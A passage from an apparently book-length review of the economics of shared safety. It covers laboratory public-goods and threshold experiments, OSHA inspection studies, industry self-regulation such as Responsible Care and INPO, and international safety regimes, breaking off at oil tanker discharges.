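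One possible reason is that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total rises, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. People may also dislike options that doom particular people, and prefer to give everyone the same chance. The wording of the question also matters. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 percent of participants chose the certain outcome when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, but 78 percent chose the gamble when it described the same outcomes as deaths.

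One of the exceptions was a study of nuclear power, in which people cared more about how many an accident would kill than about how likely it was, perhaps because they dread nuclear accidents and can't control them. A study of road accidents that used a similar method found no such aversion to large death tolls. The aversion may therefore depend more on the technology than on the number of deaths.

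This evidence gives a government little reason to count each life as worth more when many people die together. But all the studies used hypothetical choices, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are a poor guide to how people feel about extinction. Extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, which separate accidents would not do. Even modest concern for those generations can change how much spending is justified. If people valued one future generation the size of today's population, optimal spending in Jones's baseline model, with its units corrected, would rise from zero to about 2.5 percent of GDP a year.

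## Laboratory experiments on shared safety

In laboratory experiments, unlike surveys, people spend and lose real money, so economists can see whether they free-ride, whether they settle on a common level of safety, and what makes them keep to it.

### The standard game

In a common version of the public-goods game, four people get 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays every player 0.4 tokens, so it is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens. If one player keeps her 20 while the others give all of theirs, she ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. Selfish players would therefore give nothing and end up with 20 each.

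Real players usually start by giving about half of their tokens, then give less over the rounds. The decline seems to depend on what they learn about each other, since many people will contribute if others do and stop when they see others holding back. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) don't expect a decline in games where players get no feedback between rounds.

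Companies may behave similarly. A company willing to follow a safety rule may stop if it sees its rivals breaking the rule without penalty. This is a reason for a regulator to act on early violations, even minor ones.

### Weakest links in large and small groups

The best-known test of a weakest-link good, where only the smallest contribution counts, comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes it in detail. In each round, 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each player then earned, in dollars,

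0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. But a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

When everyone else chooses 7, nobody can gain by choosing less, so free-riding isn't the problem. Yet effort fell sharply after a first round in which choices varied widely, and within ten rounds 72 percent of the players were choosing 1.

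The likely reason is that they didn't trust everyone else to choose 7. If we assume for simplicity that the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays more on average only if there is more than a 50 percent chance that all of them will choose 7. A player with one partner therefore needs to be just over 50 percent sure that the partner will choose 7, while a player with 15 partners needs to be about 95.5 percent sure of each.

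Pairs did much better. When the same two people stayed together, 90 percent of players reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend.

The experimenters also tried making effort free. In the large groups, 84 percent of players then chose 7 in the first round, and 96 percent did by the fifth. When effort cost money again, 84 percent were choosing 1 within five rounds, even though nearly everyone had just chosen 7. A temporary subsidy for safety equipment might fail similarly once it ends.

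A legal minimum would work better in this game. If nobody could choose less than 5, each member of a group that fell to the minimum would still earn $1.10 per round, 40 cents more than at an effort of 1. Instructions can also help. In other experiments, fixed groups reached the best outcome when someone credibly told them to aim for it, though groups with changing members also needed bonuses.

The evidence for the collapse is stronger than the size of the original study suggests. Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) point out that van Huyck and colleagues had only seven independent observations, because players in the same group influence one another. However, Crawford reports that other researchers found similar results in similar games.

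People can also avoid the collapse by choosing their partners. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, found that letting players do this led to fully efficient coordination and raised welfare by about 50 percent. They report that in the early rounds, players who made a high effort excluded those who made a low effort, who then learned to raise theirs. An industry association that can expel careless members might have a similar effect. But excluding players in the game also protects the others from their low effort, while expelling a chemical company from an association would not protect others from an explosion at its plant.

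### A target that everyone must help to reach

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which groups of six had ten rounds to collect €120. Each player started with €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 per round. Players kept whatever they hadn't given if the group reached the target. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the treatment.

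A player who gave a fair share of €20 would keep the other €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody gave anything, each player would keep an average of €4 at the 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Reaching the target was therefore clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. Even then, half of the groups succeeded, and the rest narrowly missed. At the lower risks, groups generally failed.

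At 10 percent, the target cost more than the protection was worth, so the failures there don't show a lack of cooperation. A regulator who set such a target would be asking for more safety than the Samuelson condition justifies. The failures at 90 percent are more worrying, because half of the groups lost money they could have saved, even though everyone knew the target, the danger and what the others had given so far.

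### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In Milinski's game, players knew exactly how much they needed to give, but for many real hazards nobody knows how much precaution is enough. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of this uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be made little difference, but uncertainty about how much was needed to prevent it sharply reduced contributions. According to Carlsson and colleagues, groups of ten gave an average of 150.9 chips when they knew they needed 150, and 77.2 when the threshold was uncertain.

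Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the amount of uncertainty. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15.

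Their theory predicts a sharp change in behaviour. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide. Within that range, another chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, so it is worth buying only if

15 / R ≥ 0.95

This holds when R is no more than about 15.8. If the range is 20 chips wide, an expensive chip is worth €8 to the whole group but only €0.80 to the buyer, including the €0.05 return, so each player has a reason to leave the buying to others.

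| Threshold, in chips | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

The results fit the prediction well. Widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 chips to 20 ended successful cooperation, although the average threshold stayed at 150 chips.

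This is a strong argument for stating a safety standard as a clear number. A government can decide when a penalty applies even if it doesn't know where the danger begins. In the game, a reliable €15 fine for any group that bought fewer than 160 chips would give players the same reason to cooperate as a known natural threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly conclude that when the natural consequences are too uncertain to deter people, countries need to enforce an agreement themselves, for example with trade restrictions.

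Research that narrows the range of possible thresholds could also help, but it may arrive late. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Participants played in groups of six with $40 each, and lost 90 percent of their remaining money if their group's contributions fell short of the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through the game some of these groups were unexpectedly given a narrower range.

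| What the group knew | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119.00 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.40 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109.40 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124.20 | 70% |

The experiment confirmed that an uncertain threshold makes cooperation harder. The narrower warning significantly increased how much groups gave in the second half. The success rate also rose from 30 to 70 percent, but this could be due to chance because each treatment had only ten groups. The wider warning made no significant difference.

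Even after the narrower warning, only 20 percent of groups gave the $132 ($22 per player over the whole game) that would have made them completely safe. Most groups ended up nearer the middle of the range. A regulator who wants a margin of safety should therefore build it into the required number, because people may not add one themselves.

Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which people cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold and the harm grew with each missing contribution. In another earlier experiment, an intermediate target halfway through the game modestly improved a group's chance of reaching the final one. A long safety programme could similarly set intermediate deadlines.

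### Uncertainty and the weakest link

Carlsson and colleagues compared the sum and weakest-link rules. They put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. The first ten tokens a student gave cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €0.50 each. The sum rule required the group to give a certain total, while the weakest-link rule required every member to give a certain number. If a group failed, each member lost €15.

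The students played once without communicating. They then moved to new groups, told each other how much they planned to give and played again. They learned nothing about the first round's results in between. The average chances of reaching the threshold in the second round were:

| Rule | Threshold known | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60% (150 tokens in total) | 74% (140 to 160) | 50% (100 to 200) |
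| Weakest link | 90% (15 tokens each) | 46% (14 to 16) | 15% (10 to 20) |

In the weakest-link case, groups almost always succeeded when the threshold was known. Of the 100 players, 99 gave at least 15 tokens, and the only group that failed had one member who gave 10. With a wide range of possible thresholds, many more groups failed, although the average contribution hardly changed. About 5 percent of players gave nothing, which is enough to put at least one of them in about 40 percent of randomly formed groups of ten. Four of the ten groups were certain to fail because somebody gave less than the lowest possible threshold.

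Theory had suggested the opposite. With a wide range, groups under the sum rule had no equilibrium in which everyone gave the same positive amount, while groups under the weakest-link rule had several. But players are unlikely to reach an equilibrium if they don't trust everyone else to choose it, as van Huyck's large groups had already shown.

Average compliance is therefore a poor measure of safety for hazards that resemble a weakest link. The average contribution was almost the same in the groups that succeeded 90 percent of the time as in those that succeeded 15 percent of the time. Inspectors need to find the worst operator, and operators need to know exactly what level the regulator expects.

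The results for the sum rule conflict with those of Barrett and Dannenberg, whose groups almost always failed when the threshold was uncertain. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that trust explains the difference. The Viennese students mostly kept their pledges, while those in Magdeburg gave only about half of what they had pledged under uncertainty. The Magdeburg students had also played five practice rounds, in which they may have learned not to trust each other.

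Part of the conflict probably has a simpler cause, which is that the expensive tokens cost €0.50 in Vienna instead of €1. The lower price moves the theoretical dividing line from a range of about 16 to about 33. Barrett and Dannenberg's theory therefore allows cooperation in Vienna with a range of 20, where it predicted failure in Magdeburg. The theory still doesn't explain why the Viennese groups did so well with a range of 100.

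Pledges helped under both rules. With a known threshold, they raised the success rate from 30 to 90 percent under the weakest-link rule and from 30 to 60 percent under the sum rule. The pledges were not binding, but people who expected others to do their part were more willing to do their own. Companies' public promises about safety might therefore be useful even before a government can enforce them, but they would probably do little to change the most selfish companies. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication helped groups succeed but had no effect on genuine free riders.

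### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players in a public-goods game pay to reduce the earnings of others. Players punished free riders heavily, and more so the further the free riders fell below the group's standard. A selfish player would never do this, because punishing costs money and brings no material benefit. The punishment raised contributions, and groups could sustain almost complete cooperation.

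In the four-person game, punishment can work at little cost to the punishers. A player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 by doing so, whatever the others give. Suppose each token spent on punishment takes three from the free rider. If the other three players spend five tokens between them, she loses 15 and would have done better to contribute. Each player would still gain by leaving the punishment to the others, but this second-order free-rider problem is small because five tokens are much less than the 60 the three put into the pot. In the experiments, anger at free riders was often enough to overcome it.

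Peer punishment works for a safety standard only when companies can see what their rivals are doing. Players in these experiments see exactly how much everyone gave, but a chemical company can't easily see whether a competitor's operators have bypassed an interlock. It might be tempted to accuse a careful competitor anyway.

A group can also pay for a common enforcer. *An individualistic approach to institution formation* (Ramalingam et al., 2014) cites a 1986 experiment by Toshio Yamagishi in which players could voluntarily pay into a fund for punishing people who gave too little. Contributions to the public good rose markedly. The result suggests that companies might willingly pay for inspections of their whole industry, even if each would hesitate to confront a rival alone. It doesn't show that they would pay enough, but a compulsory fee wouldn't depend on their willingness to pay.

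In 2009 Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl studied groups that could vote to create an enforcer. Players first said whether they would join, and those who joined then had to vote unanimously to create it. The enforcer made its members contribute everything but had no power over anyone who stayed out. Enforcers increased cooperation, but players often refused to create one unless the whole group joined.

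In the four-person example, three members who contribute everything get 24 tokens each, before paying for the enforcer, and the outsider gets 44. The members get more than the 20 tokens they would each have without an agreement, but many people would rather give up that gain than let someone exploit them. A voluntary safety agreement could fail for this reason even when it would benefit every company that signed it. Governments can avoid this by making the standard compulsory for everyone, or by letting an agreement take effect only when enough companies have joined.

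### From students to companies

The stakes in these experiments were small. A typical two-hour session of van Huyck's game paid between $5.74 and $35.30. Larger stakes could make people try harder to avoid a disaster, or make them less willing to pay for precautions that others might waste.

Barrett and Dannenberg also gave each student an extra €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that everyone could pay for what they lost. The threat of loss would deter a judgment-proof company less than it deterred these students, because the company couldn't pay for all the harm it caused.

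Most of the players were students spending money the experimenters had just given them. Company managers know more about their own industry, spend shareholders' money and may have moved to another job by the time an accident happens. Even two groups of students, in Magdeburg and Vienna, behaved very differently in similar games.

Most of the games also gave everyone the same resources and the same potential loss. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* instead gave the six players in Milinski's game between €20 and €60 each. Poorer players contributed more than their share, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate contributions from the poor. In an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, three rich players at first gave nothing while three poor players gave the maximum.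 The groups tended to keep this pattern, but they succeeded much more often when the rich players could pledge to make up the difference. This adds to the case for helping the poorest companies pay for their precautions.

Finally, players in these games could not lobby. A computer set the threshold and imposed the loss, and players could not ask for an exemption or hide a low contribution. This matters most for the finding that clear thresholds work. When the Viennese students knew that each of them had to give 15 tokens, the most common contribution was exactly 15. If companies also do only what a standard requires, the level of safety depends almost entirely on how strict a standard the regulator sets, and companies that find it expensive have a strong reason to argue for a weaker one.

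## What national regulators and industry bodies achieved

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. This gave economists a rare chance to measure the effects of enforcement in real workplaces. Inspectors usually visit a plant because somebody has complained or been hurt there, so inspected plants already have more injuries than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes. Simple comparisons can therefore make inspections look harmful or helpful when they have had no effect.

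### Random inspections

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms later had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, and the inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, wages, sales or firm survival. The economists counted workers' compensation claims instead of the injuries in companies' own safety logs, because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, which can look like a rise in injuries.

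Cal/OSHA selected firms for inspection at random, but the researchers didn't know which firms it had entered in the draw, so they compared the inspected firms with others of similar size in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the study's evidence as moderate, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

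The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) provided a cleaner test between 2001 and 2010, when it used a lottery to choose which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. This time researchers knew which workplaces had been passed over as well as which had been chosen. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports that in a sample of 13,251 workplaces, those chosen had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work over the year of the inspection and the next three. OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces, so the effect of an inspection was a reduction of about 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries. If inspections did nothing, a difference this large would still arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

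*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version of the study, reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9 percent. OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that lost the lottery, which makes the two groups look more alike and may explain part of the gap. But a crude correction for this raises the smaller estimate only from 4 percent to about 5. The smaller estimate deserves more weight because the researchers committed to its method in advance.

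Even at 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, each inspection averted roughly $40,000 of harm and cost OSHA about $3,400, based on the same researchers' estimate that such an injury costs about $50,000 on average. These figures leave out what employers spent on complying. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a machine-learning model predicted they would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

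### Firms that no inspector visited

Most of this benefit went to people who worked at the inspected plants. Deterrence is a public good only if it also reaches plants that inspectors never visit, and OSHA depends heavily on this wider effect. In 2016 OSHA and the state agencies inspected fewer than 1 percent of the 8 million workplaces that had to follow OSHA's rules.

An inspection alone seems to deter few other companies. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, used the same federal lottery to study how OSHA inspections affected other workplaces. When OSHA inspected one site, the rate of serious injuries at the same company's other sites fell by 2.2 percent over the next four years, and by 7.7 percent at those in the same region. At other companies nearby, any effect was too small to detect. Managers there may not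 have known about the inspection.

In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the rest. Local newspapers and trade magazines received the releases. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this cutoff to measure how the releases affected safety at neighbouring plants. Where the cutoff is $40,000, a plant that owes $41,000 is probably much like one that owes $39,000, but only the first prompts a press release. If safety then improves more among the first plant's neighbours, the publicity is the likely reason.

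In Johnson's (2017) draft of the paper, a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, a drop of 73 percent. Serious accidents fell too. Earlier research had found that inspecting a workplace reduces its own later violations by 28 to 48 percent, so reading about a neighbour's fine apparently did more than an inspection. In the published paper, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The estimate in the draft was at least 40, so the figure evidently depends a good deal on the method.

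One possible weakness is that OSHA's staff knew the cutoff and could have pushed the worst offenders over it, in which case plants on either side would no longer be alike. Companies, however, had little reason to bargain for a penalty just below the cutoff, because OSHA never announced it to the public. A second possible weakness is that violations are found only through inspections, and inspectors may have behaved differently after a press release. The fall in serious accidents eases this concern, since OSHA investigates those whether or not it had planned a visit.

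The draft also found that press releases improved safety only where unions were strong. Johnson attributes this to employers wanting to avoid trouble with their workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. An article from the American Economic Association warns that the decline of unions and local newspapers might therefore weaken the policy. Residents near a chemical plant may resemble workers without a union, since they can read about a violation but have no wages to bargain over.

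### Who pays the auditor

Governments can also leave inspection to private auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that instead paid auditors from a central pool and gave them an incentive to report accurately.

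Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, while true emissions were typically higher. Auditors who reported honestly risked losing clients to more lenient ones. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and wrongly classed far fewer plants as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution, which matters most because accurate reports alone would not have protected anyone.

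The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's independence affects safety as well as record-keeping. It doesn't show that paying auditors centrally would be enough without the incentive for accuracy. It also took place in one state, where the government could act on an honest report. Measuring a plant's emissions again could show whether the auditor had lied, but no second measurement could reveal that an auditor had understated a one-in-a-million risk of an explosion.

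### Two industries that regulated themselves

Voluntary programmes are harder to evaluate, because companies choose whether to join. OSHA reports that members of its Voluntary Protection Programs have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but a below-average rate is a condition of membership, as Levine pointed out to Congress. If 100 average firms adopted the programme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still have fewer injuries two years later by luck. Only those firms could join, so the members would seem to have improved.

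The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association for the chemical industry, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent during the 1980s, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Every member had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for how much pollution to cut, and each company reported on its own progress.

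In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's toxic emissions by how dangerous the chemicals were, and compared the plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The firms that joined Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, tended to be large, well known and dirtier than similar firms.

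Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simplest analysis they improved more slowly. From 1990, the yearly rate at which firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have advertised large cuts since joining.

King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that membership slowed firms' improvement. When they controlled for every fixed difference between firms, members no longer improved significantly more slowly than similar firms. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it might have missed a real effect in either direction. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may also have improved firms that hadn't joined, by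 drawing public attention to them. The study measured routine pollution because accidents were too rare to be much use in judging any one firm.

A company could benefit from Responsible Care's reputation without doing the work, a kind of collective action problem that Gunningham (1994) had already identified in *Policing Pollution*. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study, and antitrust law limited the other penalties it could impose.

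The nuclear industry's body put more pressure on its members. American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It sends experienced engineers, including some from other companies' plants, to evaluate every reactor in the country. It also shows the industry's chief executives a ranking of their plants in a closed session once a year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits this self-regulation with transforming nuclear safety. The title refers to the executives' belief that a disaster at one plant would seriously harm them all.

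| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms | Every US nuclear operator |
| Who checked a member | The member itself | Teams that included staff from other operators |
| Penalty for poor performance | Expulsion, which the association never used | Embarrassment before rival executives, or a report to the federal regulator |
| What another member's accident could cost | Reputation | Reputation and a share of the damages |

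A shared reputation alone can't explain the difference, because both industries had one, but it may have given them different incentives. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can defend its members' reputation by changing what people think instead of how the plants run. This approach is harder for nuclear operators if one more serious accident could turn the public against every reactor.

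Sanctions are a better explanation. INPO has no power to close a plant, but it twice gave its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO therefore depended on public enforcement even though it rarely asked for it. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said the body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

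Insurance may have added to the pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners must help pay for a large accident at anyone's plant, so each has a financial interest in how well the others operate. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, claims in the blog post *Why is INPO far more effective* that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, membership is effectively compulsory, and INPO has avoided the problem that caused many groups in laboratory experiments to fail because their members wouldn't accept an enforcer unless everyone joined.

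The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure. Every plant joined, so there were no outsiders to compare with, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was regulating the same plants throughout. Rees's book is a detailed history, which can show how INPO put pressure on its members but can't separate its effect from the NRC's. The nuclear industry also had far fewer companies than the chemical industry, which makes cooperation easier in any case.

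Responsible Care later became more like INPO. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that by 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party checks. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports that effective programmes tend to have both outside checks and a threat from government or campaigners. But Nash observes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts. An industry with a good reputation may see no need for a code, even if its products are dangerous.

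### Selling reactors to private owners

Rees thought INPO had also benefited from the lack of competition between electricity companies. But from the late 1990s, utilities whose prices the government controlled sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies, which had to compete in wholesale markets. Some politicians feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected all reactors alike. Across various measures, safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also generated more electricity. In a summary for a wider audience, Hausman (2014) wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved. The summary's explanation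 is that a competitive market gives managers a reason to avoid safety incidents, because a reactor that has to shut down after one can't sell power.

The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same path without the sales, which may not be true if the new owners picked reactors that were about to improve anyway. When plants report their own incidents, a change in the number reported can also reflect a change in reporting rather than in safety. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear stations made managers report more faithfully but had no effect on how much care they took.

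Hausman's result suggests that preventing the small faults that interrupt production often serves both profit and safety. The two are more likely to conflict when a reactor is running well and an engineer wants to shut it down to check for a rare danger. The result doesn't show that competition can replace regulation, since the NRC and INPO supervised the reactors before and after the sales.

### Public and private standards for the same hazard

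Private bodies write most safety standards. The United States had about 32,000 private standards in 1983, of which perhaps a thousand or more mattered to public safety. In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) looked for hazards covered by both a government agency's rules and a private body's. Cheit found four such pairs of rules, on grain elevators, woodstoves, aircraft fire safety and gas space heaters, and studied them through documents and 72 interviews.

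Grain dust explosions killed 146 people in American grain facilities between 1976 and 1987. The first blast is often small, but it shakes loose the dust on floors and rafters, and a layer a hundredth of an inch thick is enough to spread the flames. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, had a standard more than 50 years before the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) considered writing one. Some of the association's technical rules were surprisingly strict, but its standard concentrated on preventing sparks and had no real requirement to clean up the dust, which the industry regarded as a matter for managers. OSHA took almost ten years to write a rule that limited the dust. Cheit judged that the rule's benefits probably exceeded its costs, though the data were poor.

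The gas heaters had no chimney, so in a closed room they could use up the oxygen and produce carbon monoxide. A sensor could switch them off in time. The private committee rejected the sensor as unproven in 1971 and still gave that reason eight years later. Cheit's interviews suggested other motives. Many members blamed the deaths on customers who misused the heaters, and manufacturers feared lawsuits if a sensor failed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission first moved towards banning the heaters, then required the sensor instead. The industry added the sensor requirement to its own standard, and the commission withdrew its rule. Several employees of the private laboratory that certified the heaters doubted that the laboratory would have required the sensor without the commission.

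Across the four pairs, public standards were usually stricter and sometimes excessive, but private ones were not always lax. Private bodies tended to act early and keep revising their rules, while agencies tended to act late, often after a disaster, and then leave the rule unchanged. The two approaches could therefore complement each other, with the government setting standards where private committees avoid doing so.

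Four cases can't establish how often this happens. Cheit chose private bodies with good reputations and excluded trade associations, so private standards in general are probably worse than the ones in the study. The method also worked only for hazards that the government had already decided to regulate, which may be the ones that private bodies had handled badly. Cheit compared the rules and the process of writing them, but had little data on how many injuries each prevented.

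### Hazards that have never struck

All these studies rely on events that happen often enough to count, such as injuries, violations, emissions and minor faults. If each of America's 95 reactors had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophic accident every year, and a new rule halved that chance, the probability of no catastrophe in 50 years would be about 62 percent without the rule and 79 percent with it. Fifty years without a catastrophe would be likely either way, so they would provide almost no evidence about whether the rule worked. The record of a technology that has existed for only a few years provides even less evidence.

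Researchers can study smaller events instead, but these may have different causes. A drop in injuries is good evidence about the risk of catastrophe only if the same precautions prevent both. In 2009, OSHA publicised a lack of guardrails at a poultry plant in Georgia, among other violations. Guardrails stop workers from falling, but a company that installs them may still bypass the interlock on a pressure vessel, as operators did at Institute.

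The institutions in these studies also had disasters to learn from. Nuclear operators founded INPO after Three Mile Island, and chemical companies adopted Responsible Care after Bhopal. Each accident showed companies what could go wrong and left them with a reputation to repair. Companies may have less reason to organise, and the public may have less reason to make them, when a hazard has never caused a disaster.

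A regulator can still run useful experiments before any disaster. It could inspect laboratories at random to see whether they follow a containment rule, or pay their auditors from a central pool and check the auditors' reports. These experiments would measure compliance, but the regulator would need engineering analysis and equipment tests to judge whether compliance would prevent a disaster.

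## What international safety regimes achieved

American nuclear operators paid attention to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations partly because a federal regulator could shut their reactors. No regulator has comparable power over countries. A government that dislikes an international safety standard can refuse to sign it, or sign it and ignore it, and still benefit from the cleaner sea or thicker ozone layer that other countries pay for.

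Other countries can shut a free rider out of something else it wants, pay it to comply, or help it comply if it lacks the means. The regimes below (treaties or programmes, with their rules and organisations) differ mainly in which of these methods they use.

| Regime | In operation since | Members | What happens if a member or outsider doesn't do its part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil tanker rules (the MARPOL convention) | 1983 | About 160 countries | Ports can detain its ships or turn them away |
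| Aviation standards (the International Civil Aviation Organization, ICAO) | 1947 | 193 countries | The US and EU restrict its airlines |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1989 | 197 countries and the EU | Members restrict trade with outsiders, and a fund pays poorer members' costs |
| Smallpox eradication | 1967 | Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) | Other countries send money, vaccine and staff |
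| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 1996 | More than 90 | Other members ask it questions |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Almost 190 countries | Members can complain to the UN Security Council |

### Standards to share and standards to escape

According to *Technology Standards* (Hart, 2008), ICAO requires pilots and air traffic controllers to use English and a standard list of terms so that they can understand one another. A pilot who ignored this rule would endanger his own aircraft, so the rule needs little enforcement. A rule against dumping oil at sea needs more, because a captain can save money by breaking it while everyone else obeys.

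Abbott and Snidal based a theory of international standards on this difference in *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2001). The language rule solves a coordination problem, while the dumping rule has to overcome a prisoner's dilemma. They also distinguished physical effects such as pollution from the effects that one government's policies have on another's, and argued that each combination of problem and effect calls for its own form of governance.

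Countries that all want a shared standard can still struggle to agree on one if each prefers its own version. Hart describes how Japan, Europe and the United States adopted three incompatible standards for digital television. One organisation may face both kinds of problem. ICAO also sets standards for maintaining aircraft and supervising airlines, which a government short of money might well prefer to avoid.

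### Oil tankers

After delivering its cargo, an oil tanker used to fill some of its tanks with sea water for stability and wash out the others. About 0.4 percent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage, still clung to the tanks, and the captain pumped the oily water into the sea before reaching port. Tankers released a million tons of oil or more a year this way, about twice as much as accidents did, according to *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995).

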